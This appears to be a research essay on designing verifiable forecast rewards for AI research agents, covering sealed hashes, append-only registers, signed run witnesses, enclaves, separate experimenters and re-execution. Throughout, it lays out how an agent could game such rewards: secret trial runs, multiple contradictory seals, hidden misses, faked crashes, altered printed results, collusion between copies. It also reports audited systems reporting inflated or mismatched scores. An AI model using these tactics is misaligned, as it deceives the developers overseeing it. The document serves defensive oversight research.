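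Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a longer list for studies that use language models as experimental subjects. It includes the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the sampling settings, time and token limits, the number of retries and the treatment of refused or malformed answers. Vaccaro also shows how much such choices can matter when testing for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of models, prompts, questions and outlier rules, the results ranged from a reversed effect to one stronger than people usually show. An agent that had sealed only "language models show anchoring, probability 0.95" could pick a combination that confirmed its forecast.

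A sealed plan can still adapt to what happens, as long as it includes the rules for adapting. Vaccaro gives the example of adding 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy falls below 20%. Researchers who need to change a sealed plan can keep both versions. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) counts amendments separately and never overwrites the original criteria.

### SlowLab's locks

Ding and Feng (2026) took unusually thorough precautions in *SlowLab*, a benchmark in which AI agents run a year of simulated greenhouse trials and then recommend how to grow the crop. Before the formal run, they recorded the hashes of 167 files and six prompts, and the identities of the models and their providers. The software would not start unless everything matched these records. They locked the analysis code later, while the trials were running but before any scores existed.

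They also published salted hashes of two random seeds, one of which generates the test sites. The hashes commit them to the sites without revealing them, and they are keeping the seeds secret so that the sites stay new to future agents. They omitted the preregistration documents from the lock and recorded those documents' hashes only afterwards, from a version of the project that they had uploaded before the run.

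A lock doesn't prevent mistakes. Partway through the study, Ding and Feng found that their code was passing greenhouse settings in the wrong order to a prediction tool and to the optimization program that served as the baseline. Under a new lock, they reran all 192 baseline trials and the affected parts of 26 language-model trials, and published both sets of results. Two of the three language models scored significantly below the baseline in the original results, and all three did in the corrected results.

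Suppose an agent had sealed a 0.9 probability that all three would score significantly below the baseline. Its reward would be 0.19 on the original results and 0.99 on the corrected ones. The sealed forecast must therefore state whether a corrected rerun replaces the first result and who decides that a correction is necessary. Otherwise the agent has a reason to look for bugs only when the results contradict its forecast.

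### What a seal proves

A matching hash with a trusted timestamp proves that the forecast existed by a given time and has not changed since. It doesn't prove that the agent sealed the forecast before running the experiment, or that the outcome it reports is true. An agent that plans to invent its result can seal a success probability of 1.0 and later report success.

Preregistration mostly relies on researchers' word that the experiment has not yet taken place. The Center for Open Science, which runs the registry OSF, describes a rule that researchers who register before collecting data certify that the data do not exist. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to attest that data collection has not begun. Vaccaro concedes that this "does not guarantee compliance", but argues that it makes breaking the commitment more damaging to a researcher's reputation. An AI agent in training has no comparable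 reputation to protect, so a developer can't rely much on its attestation if nobody checks it.

### Secret trial runs

An agent could train the classifier in secret, see 72.6%, seal a forecast of 0 for "at least 73%" and then repeat the run with the same seed. It would report the real result and score 1.00.

One remedy is to make the agent use a seed that did not exist when it sealed the forecast. For example, the US standards institute NIST publishes a new random number every minute. The sealed plan can name a future number from this series, and the training script can compute its seed from that number and the published hash. Any run with this seed must have started after the seal. The agent also can't train several times and keep the best run.

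How well a new seed guards against secret trials depends on why the agent was uncertain. If its forecast of 0.7 reflects only random variation between runs, a secret trial doesn't help it predict the next run, and its expected reward stays at 0.79. But if the new schedule either always reaches 73% or never does, one trial with any seed is enough to find out which, and the agent can still earn 1.00. Most experiments probably fall between these extremes.

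Developers can also make the agent's trials visible by letting it run code only on machines that log every job, though this fails if the agent can reach other computers. The developer can refuse to start a full-size run without a seal, but banning small trials would be unwise because they are a normal part of research. Vaccaro's template instead asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and whether the results shaped their hypotheses. Nakayashiki, for instance, reports a 48-episode pilot that ran less than a minute before the files were sealed, and excludes it from the results. The developer can check such disclosures against the job log. It could also show the same pilot results to an outside forecaster and reward the agent only for predicting better than the forecaster.

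Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues (2023), who find it hard to see the benefit of preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make preregistration more necessary, because researchers can try many versions until one works. That is a good reason to seal the forecast, but a 30-second experiment is also easy to run in secret before sealing it.

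A stronger protection is to keep the data that decides the result away from the agent. Zhang (2026), in *Hard to Fool*, built a system in which a language model proposes trading rules and fixed code tests them on past prices. The system splits the prices into three periods and opens the last one only once for each rule, after saving a permanent receipt. If the test then crashes, the rule doesn't get another try.

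One candidate traded options on QQQ, a fund that tracks large technology companies. Its Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, was 2.94 in the first period and 3.34 in the second, but 0.26 in the last. An agent that relied on the earlier results to forecast a 0.95 chance of passing the final test would have scored about 0.10. The developer could similarly keep the classifier's test images private and score the finished model itself.

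### Several seals for one experiment

An agent could seal one forecast of 0 and another of 1, wait for the result, and open only the one that turned out right. Both hashes and both timestamps would be genuine. For ten experiments with yes-or-no outcomes, 1,024 sets of sealed forecasts cover every possible combination, so one set is certain to be perfect.

To catch this, the developer needs a register that records every seal and never deletes any. Zhang's system keeps such a record as a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits, removes or reorders an entry, the hashes no longer match and the system stops. Anyone who controls the only copy could still rebuild the whole chain with different entries, so the keeper should regularly publish the latest hash somewhere else. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an AI research agent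 keeps its own append-only records, including plans it commits before the experiments. These records are useful to a reader who trusts the agent, but an agent with an incentive to cheat shouldn't keep its own register.

Registries for human researchers differ in whether outsiders can count the plans. According to OSF's *Registration and Preregistration FAQ’s*, researchers can never edit or delete a registration, and a withdrawn one leaves basic details behind. They can keep a plan private for up to four years, after which it becomes public, so contradictory plans eventually become visible. AsPredicted issues a time-stamped document with its own web address, but according to ZBW's *AsPredicted* page, it has no searchable directory, so outsiders can't count the plans that researchers never share.

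Even a complete register can be misleading if it doesn't show who made each entry. Foresight Arena allows one commitment per agent per round, but anyone with an Ethereum address can enter an agent, so one person could enter a hundred and advertise the best record. A developer training its own agents is in a better position because it knows how many copies it is running and can count all their sealed forecasts for the same experiment together.

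The developer could then average the reward over all seals for the experiment. Sealing both 0 and 1 would always earn 0.50, less than the 0.75 from a single forecast of 0.5. Alternatively, the developer could make agents open their seals before the result is available. In Foresight Arena, the deadline for revealing forecasts comes before the system reads the outcomes.

### Misses that the agent leaves out

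An agent that seals only one forecast per experiment can still leave the ones it gets wrong out of its report. Suppose it forecasts a 0.7 probability of an event in each of 100 experiments, and the event happens in 70 of them. If it reports only those 70, its reported hit rate rises from 70% to 100%.

| Treatment of the 30 misses | Experiments scored | Hit rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
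| The agent reports them | 100 | 70% | 0.79 |
| The agent drops them | 70 | 100% | 0.91 |
| The agent drops them, and each missing result scores 0 | 100 | 70% | 0.64 |

*How to Crack Pre-registration* describes selective reporting and warns of "infinite re-experimenting", where a researcher repeats a study until the data fit the hypothesis. Reporting failures makes a record look less impressive. In *Knowing the Store*, a study of AI memory systems, Mullick and Tüzün (2026) recorded each of 106 predictions before the run that tested it, and report that 34 were wrong. Their success rate was 68%, but it would have been 100% if they had left out the failures.

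The simplest rule is to give a reward of 0 for every forecast that the agent doesn't open or resolve by a deadline. Even the least accurate forecast earns at least 0 when it is resolved, so the agent can't gain by hiding a miss. If the rule instead recorded that the event did not happen, an agent that had forecast a 0.1 chance of success could hide an unexpected success and earn 0.99 instead of 0.19.

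Foresight Arena leaves unresolved events out of the score, which is reasonable because its agents do not control whether a Polymarket question is resolved. An agent running its own experiment, however, could make sure that an unwelcome result never arrived. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026), on coordination through blockchains, suggests that agents pay a deposit when they commit and lose it if they never reveal what they committed to. In training, a reward of 0 for unresolved forecasts has much the same effect.

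### What the rule costs honest agents

Programs also crash by accident. If 10% of runs crash regardless of how the experiment was going, an honest agent with a 0.7 forecast averages a score of 0.9 × 0.79, or 0.71. If 30% crash, it averages 0.55. Large and unfamiliar experiments tend to crash more often, so the rule gives agents another reason to choose small, safe ones.

A gentler rule would treat a crash as an ordinary miss, which scores 0.51 at a forecast of 0.7. With a 10% crash rate, the honest agent would then average 0.76. But the probability of a recorded success would now be 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, so the agent would score best on average by forecasting 0.63 instead of 0.7. A flat reward of 0 for crashes is harsher but doesn't distort the forecast, because the agent gets 0 whatever probability it stated.

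If crashed runs never counted against the agent, it could stop any run that seemed likely to miss the forecast. If each restart came with a new seed, it could keep restarting until a run matched the forecast. Restarting from the same seed removes this advantage, at least if the same code and seed reliably produce the same result.

Before the final test of the QQQ rule, Zhang discovered that the frozen plan, saved in a temporary folder, was gone. Zhang rebuilt it and confirmed that it reproduced an earlier Sharpe ratio to six decimal places. An agent that lost its salt could not recover by rebuilding its forecast, because without the salt even a perfect copy could not be matched to the hash. The register should therefore store an encrypted copy of the forecast and salt.

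Recent studies decide in advance which failures may be retried. Nakayashiki allowed two retries per step and needed only five in 10,800 model calls. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) lets an interrupted run resume only if its log exactly matches the beginning of the sealed plan. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) records a failure category for each failed trial, which makes crashes easier to tell apart from disappointing results.

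SlowLab counts formatting errors and exhausted budgets as the agent's own failures, but Ding and Feng restarted trials after lost connections. They kept the records of all seven interrupted attempts. A fault in their own software caused one trial to need more than the two retries the plan allowed, and they recorded their decision to allow more. The researchers judged which crashes should not count against the agent. An agent that made this judgement about its own runs could excuse wrong predictions by classing them as crashes.

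## Having someone else run the experiment or read the result

An agent that has sealed its forecast can still invent the result. To prevent this, the developer has to take over some of the agent's other roles. A fixed evaluator is a program that computes the score and saves it where the agent cannot edit it. A witness is software that monitors the agent as it runs its own experiment and signs a record of the run. A separate experimenter is another agent that builds and runs the experiment from a description. The table shows who would do what in the classifier example.

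| Arrangement | Writes the training code | Runs the training | Produces the accuracy figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The agent | The agent | The agent |
| Fixed evaluator | The agent | The agent | The developer's program |
| Witness | The agent | The agent, under observation | The agent's script, in a signed record |
| Separate experimenter | Another agent | Another agent | Another agent or the developer's program |

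### A fixed evaluator

*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) describes a system in which a language model, Z.ai's GLM-4.7, designs algorithms by following the steps of the scientific method. Its task was to write a program that finds the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. In each cycle, the agent wrote down a hypothesis and the range in which it expected the score to fall before changing the code. In the next cycle, it compared its prediction with the real score.

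A separate program, which Smith calls the trust-boundary validator, scored each new version and decided whether to keep it. The agent could not modify this program, see the answers to the benchmark or alter the test data. The algorithms it wrote received DNA sequences as input and had no access to files or the internet.

Smith then compared ten versions of the system, most of them lacking one or more of the steps. Five versions kept the predictions in full. The real score fell inside the predicted range 49% of the time in the complete system, and between 32% and 61% of the time across the five versions. The 32% came from the version that no longer made the agent compare its predictions with the results. In four of the five versions, most misses fell below the range, so the agent had expected better results than it got, and in the fifth the misses were evenly split. The predictions did not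 improve during a run, and a version that made no predictions scored no worse than the complete system. An agent that judged its own predictions could have hidden this overconfidence by reporting scores inside its ranges.

A fixed evaluator guarantees only that its own code computed the score. During Smith's study, a temporary leak let two runs read the study's leaderboard and submit identical copies of another run's winning algorithm. Smith deleted all 36 runs from that period.

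Agents also learned to do well on the benchmark without getting better at the real task. Smith's benchmark used synthetic data, and a held-out test used real genomic data. In one run, the held-out score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699 as the benchmark score kept climbing. Another program with a very high benchmark score found no patterns in real data. An agent that forecast a high benchmark score for either program would have been right, so the developer should define the forecast event on data that the agent has not optimized against.

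The evaluator should also apply a fixed rule instead of asking a model for its verdict. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave four agents simulated monthly investment returns and eight possible predictors. The agents had to build a forecasting model and say whether it would beat the historical average. When none of the predictors was related to the returns, the agents claimed success in 16 to 44% of samples, while a standard statistical test found a predictor in 8% of the same samples.

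Liu then told three of the agents to claim success only if they could reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% significance level. This one-sentence instruction reduced their false claims from 20–41% of samples to 0–3%, but they also missed more of the real predictors. The detection rate fell from 74% to 45% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 59% to 6% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Nobody was rewarding these agents for forecasts, yet what they counted as a success still depended heavily on the wording of the request. If a program compares the accuracy with a sealed threshold, the wording can't affect how the forecast is resolved.

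### Would scoring predictions create another target to game?

Smith doubts that evaluating an agent's predictions would make them better. Smith thinks it would create "a second optimized proxy with no guaranteed coupling to artifact quality". The agent would learn to score well on its predictions, but not necessarily to write better algorithms.

Smith's experiments don't test this objection, because nobody rewarded or trained GLM-4.7 for accuracy. Smith only asked it for predictions and let it read its past mistakes, which did not make it accurate. Some evidence suggests that training can help. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model that learned to forecast from the outcomes of prediction-market questions. Its calibration error, the gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell by 31%, and its accuracy rose. However, the model could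 not influence those outcomes, so it could improve its score only by forecasting better.

Some evidence suggests that a forecast reward can also improve the work itself. Ge and colleagues trained a coding agent to forecast its test results, and it solved more tasks than a matched agent without forecasts. This is one result from software repair, where the tests were closely related to the final task.

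Smith is right that nothing guarantees such a connection. An agent could resubmit an unchanged algorithm, predict its known score and receive the full forecast reward every time. But a fixed evaluator makes it safer to reward success as well as accurate forecasts, because the agent can no longer claim a success that did not happen.

Suppose the agent could instead try a change with a 0.3 chance of improving the algorithm. An honest forecast would earn 0.79 on average, or 0.21 less than resubmitting the old version. If the developer adds a bonus b for each real improvement, the change earns an extra 0.3b on average, so it is the better choice when b is above 0.70. For a change with probability q of success, the bonus must exceed 1 − q. A bonus of 1 point is enough for any change that has a chance of working.

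The same bonus removes the agent's gain from forecasting failure and then sabotaging the experiment. It does not distort the forecast, because the agent receives the bonus regardless of the probability it stated. But the bonus also gives the agent a stronger reason to exploit weaknesses in the benchmark.

### A witness that signs the record

A fixed evaluator works when the developer can score a finished product, such as a trained classifier. In many experiments, though, only the agent's own script measures the result, such as how much memory a method uses during training. In those cases, a witness can establish what the script printed and which code printed it.

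*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) proposes such a system for human researchers. In computer security, nonrepudiation means that someone cannot later deny an action they took. Keita and Homan define experiment nonrepudiation as having a tamper-evident record that ties the reported numbers to a specific computation and that the author cannot later alter or deny. This differs from reproducibility, which is whether someone else could rerun the experiment. They list six properties that any such system must have. The last column applies them to an agent that reports its own results.

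| Property | Requirement | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Passivity | The observer does not change the computation | The observer could itself alter the accuracy |
| Data blindness | The observer never reads the dataset | Nobody could use it with confidential data |
| Execution-binding | The record links the numbers to one run, with hardware activity to match | The agent could attach an invented number to an idle machine |
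| Tamper-evidence | Any change to the record invalidates its signature | The agent could change 72.6% to 73.4% after the run |
| Author-key separation | An independent service holds the signing key | The agent could sign a record that it had made up |
| Independent verifiability | Anyone can check the signature with a public key | Outsiders would have to trust the agent |

They also state the guarantee mathematically. Let R be the observer's record of a run. Someone who wants to pass off a different record R* needs a signature σ* that the verification program accepts. For the attacks the system covers, the probability of this is at most

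Pr[R* passes with σ*, and R* ≠ R] ≤ ε(signature) + ε(hash)

where the two terms on the right are the chances of forging a signature and of finding two records with the same hash. Both are practically zero. The guarantee is that the record has not changed since the observer made it, which leaves open whether the numbers in it were true to begin with.

Keita and Homan built a working version called K-Veritas. A researcher types "kveritas run" before the usual command, and the software copies everything the program prints and extracts the results from that output. It also hashes the source files before and after the run, and measures processor, memory, graphics card (GPU) and disk activity every second. At the end, it reduces the whole record to one SHA-256 hash and sends only this hash, not the results or the data, to a remote service, which signs it.

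When Keita and Homan wrote their paper, the public registry held 43 records. One describes the training of a small language model on simple stories. It lists a single run lasting 2 hours and 23 minutes, a peak GPU load of 99%, the random seed and a final validation loss of 1.1907. K-Veritas also checks whether the hardware measurements rise and fall together, as they should if they come from one computation, and here they did.

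Another record covers an evaluation that took 1.8 seconds. K-Veritas took only eight measurements, which showed no processor or GPU use, and marked them as too few to judge. The signature still ties the printed figures to the code, but the hardware data can't confirm that any real work took place. Quick experiments therefore produce weaker evidence than long ones.

### What gets past the witness

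K-Veritas takes its numbers from the program's output, so it can sign a false number. An agent could train the classifier properly and add a final line to its script that prints 73.4% instead of 72.6%. Keita and Homan consider a similar attack, where a script does heavy computation and then prints results the author chose. They argue that this takes most of the work of real research. That may discourage a person who wants to avoid the work, but it would discourage an agent less, because the agent could run the real experiment on the developer's machines and change only the last line.

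The false line would stay in the signed copy of the code, where a reader could find it. The developer can also require the agent to use an approved scoring script and check that the script's hash in the signed record matches the one sealed with the forecast.

K-Veritas registers every run with the remote service as soon as it ends, including failed and interrupted runs, to prevent researchers from reporting only their best one. The final record shows how many runs there were and how many the researcher kept. Keita and Homan concede that this does not cover runs outside the observer. They also acknowledge that a compromised operating system or malicious firmware could feed the observer false measurements, and that a thief with the signing key could certify anything.

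A developer can close some of these gaps more easily than a conference can, because an AI agent usually works on the developer's machine, whereas human authors own their computers. The developer can run the witness outside the agent's part of the machine, deny the agent administrator rights and block its access to other computers. These measures work only if the agent doesn't find a way around them. But a developer that wants to convince outsiders of its own results is in the same position as a human author.

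K-Veritas can also log an agent's actions. The developer specifies in advance which kinds to record, such as file changes or tool use. The software writes each of these actions to a hash chain, with the agent's name, before letting it take effect. If starting a training run is on the list, the agent can't run a secret trial through its normal tools. Keita and Homan do not accept a log that the agent is merely instructed to keep, because the agent could act without making an entry.

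According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, these systems usually let the agent decide whether to record a run and compare the record with the report, and agents rarely do both unprompted. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes an exception, a research assistant whose software builds the lab notebook by observing the agent.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, often called an enclave, can protect a run even from someone who controls the operating system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes it as an isolated region of a computer whose memory the operating system cannot read because the processor encrypts it.

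*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes how an outsider can tell what software the enclave is running. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. As the enclave starts, it computes hashes of the software it loads and signs them with this key, producing a signed statement called an attestation. The outsider compares the hashes with those of the software they expect and checks the signature against the manufacturer's published certificates. The comparison is most useful if anyone can rebuild the software from public source code and get exactly the same hash. Otherwise the outsider knows that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not which one.

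*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) uses enclaves to certify the results of AI safety tests. The auditor sends the enclave encrypted test code and data, and the model's owner sends the encrypted model. The enclave runs the test and publishes the result in a public log, with an attestation that ties it to the hashes of the model, code and data. A developer could certify the classifier's accuracy in the same way. If someone then changed the accuracy to 73.4% or swapped the test images, the result or the data's hash would no longer match the attestation.

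Their prototype was expensive because its enclave could not use GPUs. They ran a compressed version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on three benchmarks with 500 prompts each:

| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| No enclave, 4 processor cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| No enclave, GPU | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave thus cost 2.2 times as much as the same processors without one. Schnabl and colleagues also report that it cost 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but that ratio is for the processors without an enclave. By their prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

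Newer GPUs can run inside an enclave, which removes most of this overhead. Trask and colleagues tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on an Nvidia H100, using safety prompts that the model's owner was not allowed to see. They cite Nvidia's figure of less than 5% for the computing overhead. They found that legal agreements and code review, which people still had to do by hand, delayed them more than the computing did. They used a single GPU, and extending the method to large clusters is still future work, so it is not yet practical for certifying the training of a large model.

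Users of an enclave still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues cite several attacks that have broken the protection of particular chips. They suggest running the same test on hardware from different manufacturers so that people can choose which attestation to believe, though secret data could leak from each additional machine.

The Gemini test also required trust in Google, which owned the model, supplied the cloud computers and ran the services that signed and checked the attestation. Outsiders could not reproduce every part of the software exactly, and some of Google's code was closed to inspection. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the nonprofit that judged the model's answers, knew about the closed code and accepted the arrangement. The test shows that the method works in practice, but it would not have satisfied someone who suspected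 Google of cheating.

An enclave also runs a rigged experiment as faithfully as an honest one, and the attestation will correctly certify its result.

### A different agent runs the experiment

The developer can make this harder by not letting the forecaster write the code. *TasteVal* divides research between a Researcher, the model under test, and a Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8. The Researcher chooses the experiments, describes them in words and interprets the results. The Coder writes the code, runs it on one H100 GPU and reports what happened. *TasteVal* separates the roles to measure research judgement apart from coding skill, and it does not reward forecasts. But the same division would also work for a forecast reward, with the Researcher making the forecasts and the Coder running the experiments and reporting the results.

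The software blocks the Researcher from running programs and from reading the Coder's code. The Coder must run each experiment as described. If an important detail is missing, it marks the experiment as failed and explains what it needs to know. It may not run extra variants, suggest next steps or draw conclusions. The Coder scores the finished product with a fixed script on two datasets. The Researcher sees only one of the scores, and the other determines the final result.

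Two more models check what the two agents send each other. One rejects descriptions that are too vague, dictate the code or would reveal the hidden test data. The other rejects reports that contain hidden scores or research advice. The first check would also help with forecasts, because an outcome is easier to dispute when the experiment wasn't fully specified. When expert human researchers took the Researcher's role, the first model rejected about 5.6 of their descriptions per run, three quarters of them for missing details. It rejected about 0.5 per run for Claude Opus 5.5.

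To test whether dividing the work impairs research, *TasteVal* also had Opus 4.8 do the whole job alone. Each arrangement had six attempts at each of eight tasks. The study measured how efficiently the model used computing time compared with a human expert, where 1 means equally efficient. Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 with a separate Coder and 0.80 alone, a ratio of 1.05 (95% interval 0.69 to 1.67). The study found no measurable difference, but the interval is wide enough to include a 31% loss or a 67% gain from dividing the work. The comparison was slightly uneven because the agent that worked alone had a higher reasoning setting than the Coder.

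Dividing the work cost more. Model fees averaged $190 per run with all the separate agents and $101 with the single agent. Each run also had up to 40 hours of GPU time, which *TasteVal* prices at $2.50 an hour. If both arrangements use all of it, the totals are about $290 and $201, so the separation adds about 44% to the total cost. The percentage would probably be smaller for experiments that need more computing, because using a separate Coder does not by itself require a second training run.

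The single agent also did about three times as many training runs but scored its work about half as often, and it was slightly more likely to chase random variation in the validation score. A separate experimenter may make a researcher more selective about what to test, though the overall results were too close to show a benefit.

### How a separate experimenter can go wrong

A separate experimenter can still make mistakes. Suppose its errors reverse the recorded outcome in 10% of experiments. An experiment with a 0.7 chance of success then has a 0.66 chance of being recorded as a success, and an honest forecast of 0.7 scores 0.77 on average instead of 0.79. More confident forecasts lose more. An honest forecast of 0.99 scores 0.89 instead of 0.99, and the agent would do slightly better by forecasting 0.89. Random errors like these therefore teach the agent to be less confident than it should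 be, but unlike false reports, they do not favour it.

Even a careful experimenter adds some uncertainty, because two correct programs can implement the same description slightly differently. *TasteVal* tested how well models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments. It repeated some runs to estimate how much of the error was unavoidable, but this estimate leaves out variation from the Coder's choices. A forecaster has to allow for these choices, so a precise description improves the forecast as well as the experiment.

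Some developers check the implementation before they count the result. *From Trajectories to Evidence* (2026) describes a system that tests whether the code makes the proposed change and whether the run finished and followed the evaluation plan. The system keeps runs that fail these tests for diagnosis, but they can't support a claim. When an agent is rewarded for accurate forecasts, whoever does this check should not know the forecast or the outcome, because they could otherwise look harder for faults in runs that contradicted the forecast.

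The experimenter should not know the forecast either. In Kanke's study, the agents that ran the experiments saw neither the forecasts nor the proposing model's name. They did receive the hypothesis and the threshold, which reveal what result the proposer was looking for. A developer could also withhold the threshold. An experimenter training the classifier needs to know the learning-rate schedule and how to measure accuracy, but only the resolver needs to know that 73% counts as a success.

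A hint about the expected result can affect how an agent reads the data. Liu gave three agents identical samples but varied the instructions. One version included a statement that earlier research pointed to a real signal, and another included a statement that forecasting was very unlikely to work. The table shows how often each agent claimed success.

| Agent | Discouraging sentence | No added sentence | Encouraging sentence |
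|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

*TasteVal*'s Coder reports numbers and is not allowed to interpret them, which leaves less room for this kind of influence. But it still decides when its code is working. If it expects 73% and measures 60%, it may look for a bug, fix one and rerun the experiment, whereas it may stop looking if it measures 74%. Every number it reports would then be a real measurement, but the remaining errors would tend to favour the expected result.

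Another copy of the same model may not be very independent. In Kanke's study, a separate instance of the proposing model carried out 58 of the 412 completed experiments. This was a minor concern there because nobody was rewarding the forecasts. If a developer rewards both copies in training when the forecast is right, the copies could learn to cooperate without communicating, like the traders in Chakraborty and Das's model. A developer can avoid this by keeping the experimenter fixed during training, as *TasteVal* does with its Coder, or by rewarding it only for following the experiment's description correctly.

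The forecaster can steer the result even when the experimenter is honest and accurate. If the Researcher asks for a learning rate that is certain to ruin the training, the Coder's rules require it to use that rate. *TasteVal*'s monitor would not flag this, because it checks whether a description is clear and fair to the hidden test, not whether the experiment is worth running. But the request would be in plain words, so a reader could spot the problem more easily than in hundreds of lines of code.

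## Running the agent's code again

A developer can let the agent write and run its own experiment, and then rerun the finished code on another machine. This method, called re-execution, gives the developer a result from their own run rather than from the agent's report, without hiring a second programmer.

### The procedure

In the classifier example, re-execution could work like this:

1. The agent puts its training code, the data and a list of software versions into one package. The register stores the package's hash with the sealed forecast.
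2. The developer copies this package, and nothing else, to a clean machine that the agent cannot reach.
3. The developer's software deletes any result files in the package, cuts off the internet and runs one agreed command.
4. The developer's own script scores the classifier that comes out.
5. The software compares the new accuracy with the agent's report and logs any difference.
6. The resolver scores the forecast against the new accuracy.

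Benchmarks for research agents already use most of these steps. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers and supply a script that runs everything. The researchers copied each submission to a fresh virtual machine and ran the script there, so they could distinguish results the script produced from numbers the agent had typed in earlier. The agents' scripts took 5.5 minutes to run on average.

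*PAPERBENCHX* (2026) applies the same idea to simulations in fields such as optics, chemistry and robotics. Its software counts only files that the new run generates. An agent's report may explain where to find the evidence, but it can't replace a missing file. The benchmark's builders also did a clean run of their own model solutions to find any that relied on leftover files or undeclared settings. A developer could similarly let agents rehearse with a few training steps, to find missing files before the official run.

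The agent should freeze the package before doing any full-size run of its own, because otherwise that run would serve as a secret trial. The simplest arrangement is for the agent to run only small tests and then send the frozen package straight to the clean machine. Certification then adds almost nothing to the computing bill, because the official run is the only full-size one. If the agent also does its own full-size run, the bill doubles.

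### The new result should decide the outcome

Scoring the forecast on the figure from the second run is safer than using that run only as a check and accepting the agent's figure whenever the two are close. If the agent's figure isn't used in the scoring formula, a false report can't change the score.

A check also needs a tolerance, because two runs of the same code often differ slightly. The agent can then report whichever figure within the tolerance best matches its forecast. And the developer has to decide what to do about each mismatch, which is difficult because mismatches have many causes.

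### An audit of 75 papers

The most detailed evidence on those causes comes from *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), which audits papers written by five autonomous research systems. Each system wrote three papers on each of five problems in computer systems, such as placing language models on GPUs. All five used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The auditors work at Google and built one of the five systems, also called ScientistOne.

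A language model extracted the main score from each paper. The auditors then ran the submitted code through the problem's official evaluator five times. A paper passed if its score differed from the average of the re-runs by no more than

max(1%, 3σ/|mean|)

where σ is the standard deviation of the re-run scores. The tolerance is therefore 1% for stable programs and wider for noisy ones. The auditors left out the 15 papers on one problem, balancing work across processors, because its score includes running time and so depends on the hardware. That left 60 papers, of which 42 passed. The table also shows a separate check, in which language models judged whether the method described in each paper matched the code.

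| System | Score matched the re-runs | Method matched the code |
|---|---|---|
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 |
| Sakana AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 |

*Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), Google's public summary of the work, describes the score check as a completely independent re-run. The re-run was independent of the systems that wrote the papers, but Google had an interest in its own system doing well. Human reviewers confirmed every score failure but did not estimate how many failures the audit missed. Sakana's figure for methods is low partly because the system fits the benchmark poorly.

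### Flattering mismatches and innocent ones

Meng and colleagues confirmed 22 errors in reported scores, including some in papers on the excluded problem. In 13 of them, the paper and the code measured the same thing but gave different values. Nine of these gaps were below 5%, small enough to be ordinary variation between runs, but all nine made the paper look better. If each gap had been equally likely to make the paper look better or worse, the chance of all nine making it look better would be 1 in 512. Running a noisy program several times and reporting the best score would produce this pattern without any invented numbers.

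Four of Sakana's papers reported a score from a version of the program other than the one submitted. In one case the submitted version scored 22.79, but the paper gave 25.39, which came from a later test of a variant. The system's writing stage had access to scores from the whole project and tended to report a favourable one, although one of the four papers understated its result by 4.7%. A DeepScientist paper treated a measure that should be minimized as one to maximize, so the worst result looked like the best.

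Other mismatches had more innocent causes:

| Cause | What happened |
|---|---|
| Missing files | Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs needed helper files that were absent in the re-run |
| Different evaluator | AutoResearchClaw tested programs for one problem with a patched copy of the official evaluator |
| Different settings | A Sakana program tuned itself only if a certain system setting was absent, and scored 26.26 with tuning but 22.34 without |
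| Time limit | One program ran eight baseline methods on several datasets before producing any score |
| Noise | Scores for scheduling transactions varied by 2 to 3% between runs |

AutoResearchClaw reported 12.74 for a program that scored 26.24 when the auditors ran it. Higher was better, so the agent had understated its own result. A developer that punished every mismatch as a lie would punish many mistakes of this kind. If the developer scores the forecast against the re-run, it doesn't need to know why the figures differ.

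### When the code does not run

Rerunning the code can neither confirm nor refute a result if something essential is missing. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 188 projects by AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve on published AI models. They could not check 92 of the projects, 79 of them because the data or a trained model was unavailable. Of the other 96, only 33 reproduced their reported figures.

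The auditing system distinguishes results that a re-run contradicts from results that a re-run can't test. One project reported an image-quality score of 32.24, but the re-run produced 30.66. The file that should have contained a trained model was a web page, so the system could run only the last stage of the project and labelled the result "Blocked" instead of "Mismatched".

That distinction is fair to an honest researcher, but if blocked experiments didn't count, an agent that had seen its forecast fail in its own run could omit a data file to avoid a bad score. A reward of 0 for unresolved forecasts removes this incentive. Freezing the package before the agent's own run also helps, because the agent must then choose what to include before it knows the result.

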